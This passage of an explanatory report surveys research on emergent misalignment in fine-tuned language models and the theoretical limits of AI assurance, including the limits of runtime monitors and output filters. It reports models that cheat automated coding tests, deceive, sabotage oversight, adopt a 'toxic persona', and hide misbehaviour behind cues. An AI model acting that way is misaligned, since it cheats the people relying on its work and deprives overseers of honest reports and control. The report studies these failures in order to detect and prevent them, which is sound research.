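- Models that learned from the same insecure code also behaved well if the users in the examples had asked for it, for instance to teach a class.

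The last comparison is the most informative because the answers were identical and only the requests differed. Betley and colleagues suggest that the spread depends on the intent the examples imply.

Fine-tuning on number sequences full of figures with bad associations, such as 666, had a similar effect to fine-tuning on insecure code, particularly when the test questions had the same format as the training data. Other groups got misalignment rates of up to 40% by fine-tuning on bad medical, financial and sporting advice. Misalignment also occurred in a model with no safety training, so safety training can't be the sole cause. Nor could the researchers prevent it by stopping the fine-tuning early. The model started writing insecure code before it misbehaved more broadly, but it was still getting better at writing such code when the broader misbehaviour began.

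### Making a model learn only the narrow task

There are two possible reasons why narrow training spreads. A model that gives bad medical advice but otherwise behaves well might be impossible, or it might be possible but never found by ordinary training. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) tested which is true in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*.

In the team's preliminary experiments, a model trained on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Mixing in good advice from other fields did not separate the two behaviours. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the examples were bad. When a twelfth were bad, the general misalignment disappeared, but the model also gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

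The team succeeded by penalising any change in the model's behaviour outside medicine. For each medical question, GPT-4o wrote a parallel one in another field, such as finance, with a good and a bad answer. Training then minimised

*L*(*θ*) = −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*_θ(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ) + *λ* *D*(*p*₀, *p*_θ)

The first term is the usual training loss. *p*_θ(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ) is the probability that the model with parameters *θ* gives the bad answer *y*ᵢ to medical question *x*ᵢ, so the term shrinks as bad medical advice becomes more likely. The second term compares the fine-tuned model with the original model, *p*₀, on the questions from other fields. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models' next-word probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. The number *λ* sets how heavily the loss penalises this divergence. In one version of the experiment, the best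 value was a million.

With this loss, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. A model can therefore learn to give bad medical advice without also misbehaving more broadly.

A clean score did not always show that a model had avoided learning the general trait. With a smaller *λ*, some models gave no misaligned answers until the researchers scaled up the changes that fine-tuning had made to them. These models had learned the trait, but too weakly for it to show at first. With a larger *λ*, scaling up the changes revealed no misalignment. An assurer with access to a model's parameters could run the same check.

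### Why training prefers the general solution

Soligo and colleagues compared narrow and general solutions of three kinds. One was a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's internal activity. The other two were adapters, small sets of extra parameters that training adjusts while the rest of the model stays fixed. In all three comparisons, the general solution had the advantage:

- It reached a lower loss on the bad medical advice itself.
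- It did so with a smaller norm, meaning that the changes to the model were smaller overall.
- It was more robust to noise. The team replaced the learned parameters *x* with √(1 − *ε*²) *x* + *εy*, where *y* is random noise at right angles to *x*, and raised *ε*. The loss rose faster for the narrow solution.

When the team removed the penalty and kept training, the narrow models became generally misaligned. Adding the penalty to a generally misaligned model eventually made it narrow again.

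Oddly, a general model that gives bad answers to everything is better at giving bad medical advice than a narrow model that gives bad answers only to medical questions. One possible explanation is that the narrow model has to distinguish medical questions from others, and confident mistakes add heavily to the loss. Suppose the general model gives every bad answer a probability of 0.8. Its average loss is −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22. Suppose the narrow model gives the bad answer a probability of 0.9 on 95% of the questions, but misclassifies the other 5% as non-medical and gives the bad answer a probability of only 0.01 there. Its average loss is 0.95 × 0.105 + 0.05 × 4.6 ≈ 0.33, which is higher than the general model's even though it does better on 95% of the questions.

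This remains a conjecture. Current models are very good at recognising medical questions, though some questions are borderline, such as one about jaw pain that might be a dental problem. The conjecture also doesn't explain why a model would have such a convenient general concept of misbehaviour. Soligo and colleagues found that the general solution has more influence than the narrow one on the kind of text used in pretraining, which suggests that the concept forms early.

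Adjusting the training schedule doesn't seem to help. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice while varying how the learning rate rose and fell. They found no meaningful case of a run that was better aligned than another while fitting the training data at least as well. This agrees with Soligo and colleagues, whose narrow solution fitted the data slightly worse and needed a penalty to maintain it.

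Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues tested seven ways to prevent unwanted generalisation when good examples are scarce, and found that a simple KL penalty worked better than more sophisticated methods. They also found a consistent trade-off between how capable a model became and how well aligned it stayed.

Some trade-off is likely, because the penalty applies to every change outside the chosen field, good or bad. If a developer fine-tunes a model on careful medical reasoning and hopes that its legal reasoning will improve too, a penalty on changes in legal answers would prevent that. The method therefore suits a developer who wants a specialist model and can say where its behaviour should stay the same. It is much less suitable for someone who wants good traits to spread without the bad ones.

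*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* evaluates the KL penalty and three other safeguards for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. It tests whether each safeguard prevents broad misalignment, still allows the narrow behaviour, lets the model learn harmless tasks well, and keeps the model's answers coherent. These criteria would make a reasonable checklist for an assurer.

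### Persona features

If misbehaviour spreads through a shared internal concept, that concept might be visible inside the model. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for it in GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into a very large number of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The search had four steps:

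1. They ran the model on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning it on bad data, and ranked 2.1 million features by how much their activity had risen.
2. They took the top 1,000 and amplified each one in the original model to see whether its answers became misaligned.
3. They kept the ten features with the strongest effect and checked that suppressing them made misaligned models behave better.
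4. They read the texts that activated each of the ten most strongly, to find out what it represented.

The strongest feature, which the researchers named the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Several of the others respond to sarcasm or satirical bad advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, along with their other habits.

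A reasoning model also became broadly misaligned when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward it for wrong answers, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona". A reward is a single number, with far less information than a full example answer, so the model probably already had the broader trait available.

The toxic persona feature was also a good detector of misalignment. Among the models the team examined, the rise in its activity separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. Its activity rose noticeably when just 5% of the training data was bad, though the models still showed no misalignment on the team's test questions. Misalignment appeared on those questions only when at least 25% of the data was bad for health advice, or 75% for code.

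The perfect separation comes from the same family of fine-tuned models in which the team found the feature, so it is weak evidence of the error rate on a different kind of model. The researchers also point out that their case was easy because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for, it was common, and they could compare the model before and after a short period of training. When they ranked features using only the training data, without the test prompts, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features still came in the top 100, but someone would then have had to work out which of the 100 mattered.

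### Good behaviour spreads too

Wang and colleagues also tried to repair a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. They fine-tuned it on secure code, and after 35 training steps on fewer than 150 examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which is unrelated to the insecure code, worked almost as well, with 0.5% of answers misaligned after the same number of steps.

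On broader tests, some bad behaviours had not quite returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice was also more likely to keep writing insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Good examples from another field seem to suppress the spread of bad behaviour without fully removing the original habit.

In a small student experiment, training a model on good answers in one subject improved its answers in another, even though the model had not been misbehaving beforehand. The students trained a one-billion-parameter model on 6,000 answers to bioethics questions, which GPT-4o had written using four standard principles of medical ethics. The model's alignment score on environmental policy questions rose from 77.6 to 82.4 out of 100, and its coherence score rose from 81.8 to 84.9. Much of the gain seemed to come from answering the question more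 directly, so the experiment is weak evidence about the model's values.

Developers have begun to write their guidance with this kind of spread in mind. Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules in its constitution, which describes the character it wants its model Claude to have. The constitution gives the example of a rule that Claude should always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional. If Claude learned to follow this rule even when it didn't help the person, it might start to put protecting itself above meeting people's needs, and that trait could spread to other situations. The constitution still includes a short list of absolute prohibitions for the gravest harms.

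In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its guidance around five values and dropped much of the detailed advice on style, as described in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Its main reason is that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The company is exploring training methods meant to teach models why the principles matter.

The experiments on insecure code make this approach plausible, since training on the same answers had very different effects depending on the reason the examples gave for them. But the experiments don't compare a model that learned principles with one that learned rules. It is also harder to verify that a model follows principles than that it follows rules. A tester can check whether a model always recommends professional help, but two testers may disagree about whether it showed good judgment.

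### When a model learns to exploit its reward

Training can teach a model bad habits even when the data contains no bad examples. A model that finds a way to pass the automatic tests on a coding task without solving it earns the full reward, much as the hide-and-seek agents did by surfing on boxes. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that this kind of reward exploitation in the company's production training environments could lead to broader misalignment.

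Wang and colleagues at OpenAI got a less dramatic result with models that learned to cheat on real coding problems. These models gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, so an assurer who relied on those questions would have passed them. But the models became more likely to deceive, make things up and sabotage oversight, and the toxic persona feature was more active in them.

Developers can fix the tests so that cheating earns no reward, but they can't find every gap, so some bad behaviour will get into the training. Inoculation prompting is meant to stop that behaviour from spreading. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add to each training example an instruction to show the unwanted trait, then leave the instruction out when the model is in use.

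In their simplest demonstration, the researchers trained a model on answers to maths problems, half in Spanish and half in French. It answered unrelated questions in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the Spanish training examples only, the resulting model never answered in Spanish.

For emergent misalignment, adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost eliminated the broad misbehaviour in three settings: insecure code, reward exploitation, and harmless but unpopular tastes in art and music, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The models kept the narrow behaviour they had learned, even without the instruction. The third result is surprising because those tastes aren't malicious, yet training on them made the model misaligned, and an instruction about malice prevented it.

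Tan and colleagues think the method works because the instruction makes the bad answers more probable, which leaves less for training to change. Suppose a model gives a bad answer a probability of 0.01. The loss is −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.6, and training changes the model strongly. If the instruction raises the probability to 0.5, the loss is only about 0.7, and training changes the model much less. The instruction can account for the bad answer, and the model's behaviour without the instruction changes little.

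The wording therefore matters. An instruction that described the insecure code worked, but a similar one that left out the flaws did not. Wichers and colleagues, in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that instructions that bring out the bad trait more strongly before training also work better during it. Developers can use this to compare many instructions without a training run for each. A strong instruction can be hard to find, though, because a well-behaved model tends to refuse. In tests for *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), the usual instructions often failed to bring out either bad medical advice or broader misalignment. The best of ten rewordings told the model to play a villainous adviser.

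MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation substantially reduced the spread of misbehaviour in Anthropic's training environments. An inoculating instruction in these environments might say that exploiting the tests is allowed. Anthropic has also used the method in training its production models. Developers still have to know roughly which bad behaviour to expect before they can write the instruction.

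### Misbehaviour that waits for a cue

All these remedies appear to work on the usual test questions. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) changed the questions slightly to resemble the bad training data. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

| Training | Ordinary questions | Cue | Questions with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: 20% recipes with poisonous fish dishes, 80% normal recipes | 0% | The sea or fishing | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
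| GPT-4o: 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat | Below 0.4% | Answer formatted as computer code | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1: the same mixture | Below 2.1% | The same | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o: insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chats | Near 0% | The same | 0.4% |
| GPT-4.1: insecure code that users requested for teaching | Near 0% | Question presented as class material | 7.1% |

The last row qualifies the most informative comparison in the original study. Giving the insecure code an innocent purpose did not fully stop the misbehaviour from spreading in GPT-4.1, and what remained was tied to that purpose. The same test on GPT-4o found only 0.3%.

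Dubiński and colleagues found that even mixtures with 5% insecure code left some misalignment that the coding format could bring out. Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona feature become more active at the same proportion, although their test questions showed no misalignment. The feature's activity may have reflected real misalignment that ordinary questions could not reveal.

Inoculation can leave the instruction as a cue for the unwanted behaviour. In one experiment, the training data included 90 harmless facts from Hitler's biography, presented as the model's own answers in a distinctive format. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used that format. After inoculation with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", seven of ten models did so at most 1% of the time. But with that instruction restored, the rate was close to 100%.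 Some of the models also gave their name as Hitler when told never to adopt unexpected characters, an opposite instruction that uses many of the same words.

The cue had less effect when the training data came from the model itself, as it does in most reinforcement learning. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions. Restoring the instruction produced 11.6% misaligned answers if GPT-4.1 had written the training answers and 21.6% if another model had. When GPT-4.1 had written them, similar and opposite instructions had no effect. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped. Neither method removed the problem entirely, and training on a model's own answers did not help every model.

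The remedies are still worth using because they reduce misbehaviour on ordinary questions, and often when the cue is present too. But they weaken the evidence from a clean test. A typical test draws 100 answers to each of eight questions. If all 800 are fine, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of about 0.4% on the rate of misbehaviour, but only for those eight questions in that format. An assurer needs to know what went into the training and should build test questions that resemble the worst of it.

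### What the sceptics dispute

Two papers from the summer of 2026 accept that narrow training can cause broad misbehaviour, but question how robust the evidence is and whether the effect needs a special explanation.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The results looked remarkable at first because about 40 safe examples repaired the model, and it then stayed well behaved even after the second round of risky advice.

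The cause was a difference in length, as the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid repair disappeared and the repaired model could become misaligned again. They also did not find the sudden internal shift that earlier work had reported at the start of misalignment.

This result comes from one model and mainly one kind of data, so it doesn't refute the recovery Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o. But it is a reason to check whether the good and bad examples in such an experiment differ in anything besides quality. An assurer should also hesitate to treat a quick repair as permanent, since later training on other data may undo it.

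Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation: the more an input resembles the training data, the more strongly the model applies what it learned. They took 822 prompts from real conversations and, before fine-tuning, used the model's internal activity to measure how far each prompt was from the bad training data. After fine-tuning, closer prompts tended to draw more harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship, compared with −0.07 for models without the bad training.

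The −0.73 figure somewhat overstates the strength of the relationship. It comes from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which smooth out much of the variation, and from the layer of each model where the relationship was strongest, though it held across many layers. For three of the four kinds of training data, the closest prompts were also the most open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. The relationship also held for insecure code, where the closest prompts were not the most open-ended.

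An experiment by Li and colleagues supports the argument about resemblance. They rewrote bad medical advice as computer functions and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Changing the format cut the rate of misalignment by 52.5% on average. If models learned only that the examples were malicious, the format should have mattered much less.

The critics also dispute that misalignment has a single internal direction. Soligo and colleagues had found that models fine-tuned on different bad data converge on the same one. Li and colleagues confirmed this for medical and financial advice, where the similarity was 0.77 out of a possible 1, but between medical advice and insecure code it was −0.04. A model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction cut this to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in an insecure-code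 model raised it to 15.3%. A safeguard built from one kind of bad data could therefore make a model more misaligned if the problem came from another kind.

Their case against personas is less conclusive. They told models to act evil and found that, on average, the harmfulness of the answers was almost uncorrelated with distance from the training data. They conclude that fine-tuning does something different from switching on an evil character. But the models differed widely, and in one of the four the instruction produced a correlation of −0.66, about the same as fine-tuning did. A persona also doesn't have to be equally active on every prompt. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas" that depend on cues in the prompt, which would fit both the persona features and the effect of distance.

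Ordinary generalisation can still be dangerous, and the narrow solution is no easier to reach, but treating the generalisation as ordinary helps testers decide which prompts to try first. Before fine-tuning, they can measure how far each prompt is from the training data and start with the closest ones, where the most harmful answers are likely to be. The distances only rank the prompts, so testers still have to run the fine-tuned model to find out how bad the answers are.

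Testers should also vary the wording of their questions. When Li and colleagues added a few random characters or word fragments to the end of a question, its average harm score could shift by more than 50 points out of 100, although the meaning had hardly changed. Distance did not predict these shifts. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's own harm scores predicted them better, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.75, but testers can calculate it only after collecting hundreds of scored answers from that model.

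## What cannot be guaranteed, and what an assurer can still claim

Even when testers choose their prompts or trials well, they leave nearly all the possible ones untried. There are six arguments that more tests would not be enough, and that no method could fully separate intended emergence from emergent failure. Each is partly right, but they rule out much less than they appear to.

### When success and failure have the same source

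One argument comes from the study of accidents. Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015), in *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, write about hospitals, where staff constantly adapt to the patients, time and equipment they have. Their reasoning runs as follows:

- Conditions at work vary, so people have to adjust what they do.
- These adjustments are the reason why work usually goes well.
- When something goes wrong, the cause is often an unexpected combination of the same adjustments, and no single error or broken part explains it.

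If the same mechanism produces both success and failure, nobody can remove the source of failure without also removing the source of success. This idea is called Hollnagel's equivalence principle. In an interview with AHRQ PSNet, a US website on patient safety, Hollnagel quotes his colleague David Woods as saying that "failures are the flip side of successes."

The beacon swarm fits this description well, since the rule that holds the robots together also ties them to a stalled neighbour. Hollnagel and colleagues accept that some failures come from malfunctions, but they attribute others to passing circumstances, such as a nurse's headache or a dispute between two departments. They think it may still be possible to control the conditions that led to these other failures if people understand how the work normally gets done.

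Leveson (2020), a safety engineer at MIT, rejects that proviso in *Safety III*. She agrees that safety is an emergent property of the whole system and that accidents can happen even when every component works. But she starts from hazards, which are system states that can lead to a loss people have agreed to avoid. If a valve left open after maintenance is a hazard, engineers can require workers to close it, or redesign the plant so that an open valve does no harm. They don't need to understand how workers do the rest of the maintenance. Her order of preference is to eliminate a hazard, then to make it rarer, then to stop it from causing an accident, and finally to limit the damage.

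Leveson's reply succeeds because it separates outcomes rather than causes. An open valve is recognisable whatever chain of sensible adjustments left it open. The weakness is that somebody has to describe the hazard correctly for every situation, and one of Leveson's own examples shows how this can go wrong. Reverse thrust slows an airliner after landing but is dangerous in flight, so the Airbus A320's software blocked it whenever the aircraft appeared to be in the air. When an A320 landed at Warsaw in a storm, unusual conditions meant that the software did not register the landing. It blocked reverse thrust as specified, which contributed to the aircraft crashing into a mound at the end of the runway.

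### Bounding behaviour that nobody can predict

Another argument starts from weak emergence, which is behaviour that people can discover only by simulating the system or watching it run. An assurer has to vouch for a system before it goes into use, but if only running the system reveals what it will do, nobody seems able to sort the good behaviour from the bad in advance.

An assurer can sometimes bound a system's behaviour without being able to predict it. In the Game of Life, a dead cell needs three living neighbours to come alive, so a pattern can spread by at most one cell per step in any direction. The R pentomino starts within a square three cells wide, so after 100 steps everything alive must lie within a square 3 + 2 × 100 = 203 cells wide. If the requirement is that a cell 150 cells away from the starting pattern stays dead for those 100 steps, this bound proves that it is met, even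 though the pattern inside the square remains unpredictable.

The Simplex architecture relies on the same distinction, because its proof covers any command the untrusted controller might send. This approach gives up some freedom. The R pentomino spreads far more slowly than one cell per step, so a boundary based on that worst-case speed keeps other things farther away than necessary.

Bounding also works only for requirements that set a limit. An assurer can't use it to show that a swarm will deliver the jackets or that a model's answers will be useful. The assurer may be able to prove in advance that certain harms won't occur, but usually has to run the system to find out whether it performs well.

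### What no checking program can decide

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice proved that no program can determine, for every controller, whether its code would ever misbehave. His theorem covers any property that depends on what a program does rather than how its code looks, provided some programs have the property and others lack it. No algorithm can correctly tell, for all programs, which ones have such a property.

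The proof is easy to follow for one such property. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program will ever issue a forbidden command. Take any program *P*, disable its own commands, and build a new program *Q* that does the following:

1. Run *P*.
2. If *P* finishes, issue the forbidden command.

*Q* issues the command if and only if *P* finishes, so the checker's verdict on *Q* would reveal whether *P* ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program, so the checker can't exist.

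A robot's controller is a program, and "never causes an emergent failure" is a property of the program's behavior, so no algorithm can perfectly sort acceptable controllers from unacceptable ones. This limit applies only to a checker that must handle every possible program and never be wrong, and an assurer can give up either requirement.

Giving up the first means restricting the design. If a controller has a limited number of states, a model checker can examine them all, given enough time. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) gives an example closer to language models. No algorithm can determine, for every text-generating program, whether it could ever output a given string. But an algorithm can determine this for programs that write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and do a finite amount of computing for each, as current language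 models do. It checks whether the program could have chosen each token of the string in turn.

That result has limited use because the answer will nearly always be yes: language models typically give almost every token some tiny probability. An assurer wants to know how likely harmful answers are, across more prompts than anyone can list. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of just ten tokens. No computer could check them all, even if the question is decidable in principle.

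Without the second demand, a checker can pass a program when it finds a proof of safety and reject everything else. It never passes an unsafe program, but Rice's theorem implies that any general checker of this kind also rejects some safe ones.

Suppose a robot's code sets the speed to 2 m/s under a complicated condition that can never arise. The checker can't establish that the condition is impossible, so it rejects the code. The developer then adds a last line that caps every speed at 0.5 m/s, which makes the proof trivial. This cap removes no behaviour that people wanted, but with a more ambitious controller, making the proof possible may mean giving some up.

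### What a monitor cannot enforce

A runtime monitor avoids Rice's theorem because it has to check only the current run. In 2000, the computer scientist Fred Schneider proved that if a monitor watches a single run and can intervene only by halting it, it can enforce only safety properties, the kind of requirement that engineers use to build a shield.

The monitor can act only on what has happened so far. If it halts a run, the events up to that moment must be enough to rule out the run and every possible continuation. Any requirement it can enforce must therefore exclude each bad run at some definite moment, which makes the requirement a safety property.

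"Every jacket is eventually returned" is not a safety property, because a missing jacket could always be returned later. A monitor that can only halt the robots can't enforce it, since halting them would prevent the return. Adding a deadline of 11 p.m. makes the requirement a safety property, but the monitor still can't enforce it, because the deadline will pass even if the robots are halted. This kind of monitor can enforce only safety properties, and not all of them.

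Monitors can enforce more requirements if they can do more than halt a program. Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker described edit automata, which can also hold back a program's actions and insert new ones. Suppose an AI agent makes payments for a company, and every payment needs an entry in the accounts, which the agent may write before or after paying. A payment without an entry breaks the requirement if the run stops there, but the agent could still write the entry later. A monitor that can only halt the agent must either allow the payment without knowing whether the entry will follow, or stop an agent that may have been about to write it. An edit automaton can hold the payment until the agent writes the entry, then release both.

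This works because a computer can delay a payment without harm, but it would not work for a robot that has to swerve immediately. Unlike Schneider's monitor, shields and Simplex switches can also replace an unsafe action and let the run continue.

#### Requirements that compare runs

Some requirements are impossible to check by watching a single run, however capable the monitor. Clarkson and Schneider called them hyperproperties. Unlike an ordinary property, which each run satisfies or violates on its own, a hyperproperty concerns the whole set of runs a system can produce, so a violation may appear only when someone compares runs.

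Leaking information is the standard example. Suppose a clinic's assistant has access to patients' files, and a caller asks when the clinic closes. The answer must not depend on anything in the file. If the assistant writes "6 p.m." for patients with a certain diagnosis and "six o'clock" for everyone else, the wording gives away the diagnosis. Either answer is harmless by itself. The requirement is that for every two runs *r* and *r*′,

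question(*r*) = question(*r*′) → answer(*r*) = answer(*r*′)

whatever the files contain. A monitor that receives only one of the runs can't check this.

Unequal treatment has the same structure. A tester can't tell from a single recommendation against a loan whether the model would have recommended differently for an applicant of another ethnicity. The tester can find out by submitting the same application twice with only the ethnicity changed. In effect, this combines two runs into one larger run, in which a violation shows after a finite time.

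A single pair proves little with a language model, because its output is partly random and the same application may get different answers on different runs. The tester has to compare approval rates instead. If the true rates are 60% and 50%, the tester needs about 400 applications of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

A live monitor can sometimes enforce a stricter rule instead. If it blocks all access to the patient's file during questions about opening hours, the answer can't depend on the file. This again errs towards rejection, since the assistant might have used the file harmlessly. Blocking access works less well for loans, because an applicant's postcode or employment history may reveal the detail the designers removed.

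### What a system can learn from good examples

When nobody can write out the full requirement, developers can show a system examples of what they want and hope it infers the rest. A branch of learning theory studies what this can achieve in principle. In this theory, a "language" is any set of strings, such as all acceptable answers to customers' questions.

In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) consider a learner that has a list of candidate languages, one of which is the target. An adversary reveals strings from the target one at a time, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. After each example, the learner outputs a string, and nobody tells it whether that string was valid. It succeeds if, from some point on, everything it outputs is new and belongs to the target.

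They prove that one algorithm succeeds for every countable list, meaning a list whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if it never ends. This is surprising because Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown decades earlier that for most interesting infinite lists, no learner can reliably work out *which* language is the target.

An example with two candidate languages shows why generating is easier than identifying. Suppose the target is either all strings or only the strings of even length. After any number of even-length examples, the target could still be either. But a learner that always outputs a new even-length string is right in both cases. Its weakness is that it never produces an odd-length string, even if the target is all strings. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's general algorithm has a similar weakness, because it may stay valid by generating from a smaller and smaller part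 of the target.

#### One forbidden number

Can a learner cover the whole target and still avoid everything outside it? Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, give an example in which it can't. The target is either all the integers or all the integers except one. The learner succeeds if the set of numbers it is prepared to output eventually matches the target exactly. The adversary defeats it as follows:

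1. It reveals −1, 1, −2, 2 and so on, but withholds 0. If this continued forever, the target would be every integer except 0, so the learner must at some point settle on that set.
2. As soon as the learner does so, the adversary reveals 0 and withholds a number that has not appeared yet, say 5. The learner must now settle on every integer except 5.
3. The adversary reveals 5, withholds a larger number, and carries on in the same way.

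After any finite number of examples, a missing number may be forbidden or may not have come up yet. If the learner always excludes the missing number, every integer eventually appears, so the target is the set of all integers, but the learner keeps excluding a valid number and never settles. If the learner ever declines to exclude the missing number, the adversary withholds that number forever, and the learner can still output something forbidden.

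The same ambiguity affects a general model. Unusual but legitimate requests and harmful ones may both be missing from the examples of good behaviour, so a request's absence from those examples doesn't show whether it is harmful.

Charikar and Pabbaraju point out that a learner can do nearly as well by listing 0, −1, 1, −2, 2 and so on, whatever the examples are. The list includes every valid number and at most one invalid one. That one mistake would be acceptable if the forbidden output were a wrong date, but not if it were an instruction that killed someone.

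Kalavasis and colleagues show that for every list on which identification is impossible, no token-by-token generator can learn to cover the whole target without producing anything invalid. Letting it miss a finite number of valid strings doesn't help if its range of outputs must eventually stop changing. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that for some lists, coverage doesn't improve however much invalid output is allowed.

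#### What examples of harm change

Now suppose the adversary must also eventually reveal every forbidden number and label it as forbidden. The learner can assume that all integers are valid until such a label arrives, and then drop that number. It revises its guess at most once and ends up with exactly the right set. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that with negative examples of this kind, a learner can achieve full coverage without invalid output for every countable list.

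Labels make the same difference to a detector that checks another model's output. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, prove that detecting invalid output from correct examples alone is exactly as hard as identifying the target. In the integer example, a model that can output any integer is faultless if all integers are valid and faulty if one is forbidden. A detector that receives only valid integers can't determine which case holds. With labelled examples of valid and invalid output, detection becomes possible for every countable list of possible targets.

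However, the labels eventually have to cover everything invalid. In *Safe Language Generation in the Limit*, Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos (2026) study a learner that receives examples from a target language and a harmful language, which may overlap. The learner must produce new strings that are in the target language but not in the harmful one. They prove that this is at least as hard as identification, so no learner can do it in general. The learner sees only some of the negative examples, because strings that belong to neither language never appear. A string that first appeared as valid may also later turn out to be harmful.

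Their proof shows that a perfect safe generator could be used to identify the target language. Suppose the generator is given language *A* as the target and language *B* as the harmful one. If *B* contains all of *A*, the generator has nothing safe to output, and its failure shows that *B* contains *A*. Repeating this test on pairs of candidates would put smaller languages ahead of the larger ones that contain them. The first candidate on the list that fits all the examples would then eventually be the target, which would solve a problem that Gold proved unsolvable.

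These results describe a worst case. The adversary chooses the order of the examples, the list of candidates is usually infinite, and the learner gets no feedback. Developers choose their own examples, can ask people to grade a model's answers, and don't need the model to be able to give every acceptable answer. The theory also requires the learner to produce a new string every time, whereas a real model can repeat the same refusal as often as needed.

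The positive results are just as idealised. "In the limit" means that the learner eventually succeeds, but neither it nor anyone else can tell when it has. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Generation* that even simple families of languages may require more examples than any computable bound. An assurer can't derive an error rate from any of these theorems, but they are a good reason to ask a developer what examples of harm went into training, and which kinds of harm had none.

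### What the arguments exclude

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) conclude, under cryptographic assumptions, that filters outside a model can't by themselves guarantee its safety. Such filters may still stop most ordinary misuse, but an assurer shouldn't rest the whole case on them.

The table sorts the six arguments by the kind of separation each one excludes.

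| What is impossible | Arguments | What the assurer can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect separation | Common source of success and failure; weak emergence; Rice's theorem | Block some good behaviour, or accept a stated risk |
| Separation from outside | Schneider's limit on monitors and the problem of hyperproperties; the limit on external filters | Compare runs in testing, restrict the design, examine or retrain the model |
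| Separation without examples of harm | Language generation in the limit | Collect labelled examples of harm, or settle for a narrower range of behaviour |

The limits in the first row apply to every assurer, but the others depend on the assurer's access to the model. An outside inspector who can only send prompts faces both of the others, while the developer can examine the model's internal activity, change its training and label its mistakes. The developer may therefore be able to justify a stronger claim about the same model than an inspector can, and giving inspectors more access would narrow the gap.

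None of the six arguments rules out separating one particular harm from one particular benefit. Soligo and colleagues did something similar when they trained models to give bad medical advice but behave well elsewhere. They could do this because they had examples of both the trait they wanted to confine and the behaviour they wanted to preserve.

### Wording a claim that can be defended

No evidence could support the claim "The swarm is safe." In a defensible claim, the assurer states the conditions it covers, the property they promise, how confident they are and why, the remaining risk, and what would lead them to withdraw the claim. The table gives two invented examples, one for the robot cloakroom and one for a shop's customer-service model.

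| Part of the claim | Robot cloakroom | Customer-service model |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Ten robots, software version 3.1, the mapped room, a dry floor sloping no more than 3 degrees, at most four objects per square metre | Model version 2 with its classifiers on, answering questions about orders in English |
| Property | No robot stays in front of the fire exit for more than 5 seconds | No answer contains another customer's personal details |
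| Confidence | 3,000 realistic trials of 200 seconds without a failure: 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 trials | 3,000 randomly chosen conversations without a leak: 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 conversations |
| Remaining risk | Up to a 7% chance of at least one failure in a four-hour event | Up to 20 leaks a day at 20,000 conversations a day |
| Grounds for withdrawal | One failure, an eleventh robot, new software, or a room outside the stated conditions | One confirmed leak, further fine-tuning, a changed classifier, or access to new data |

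#### Conditions

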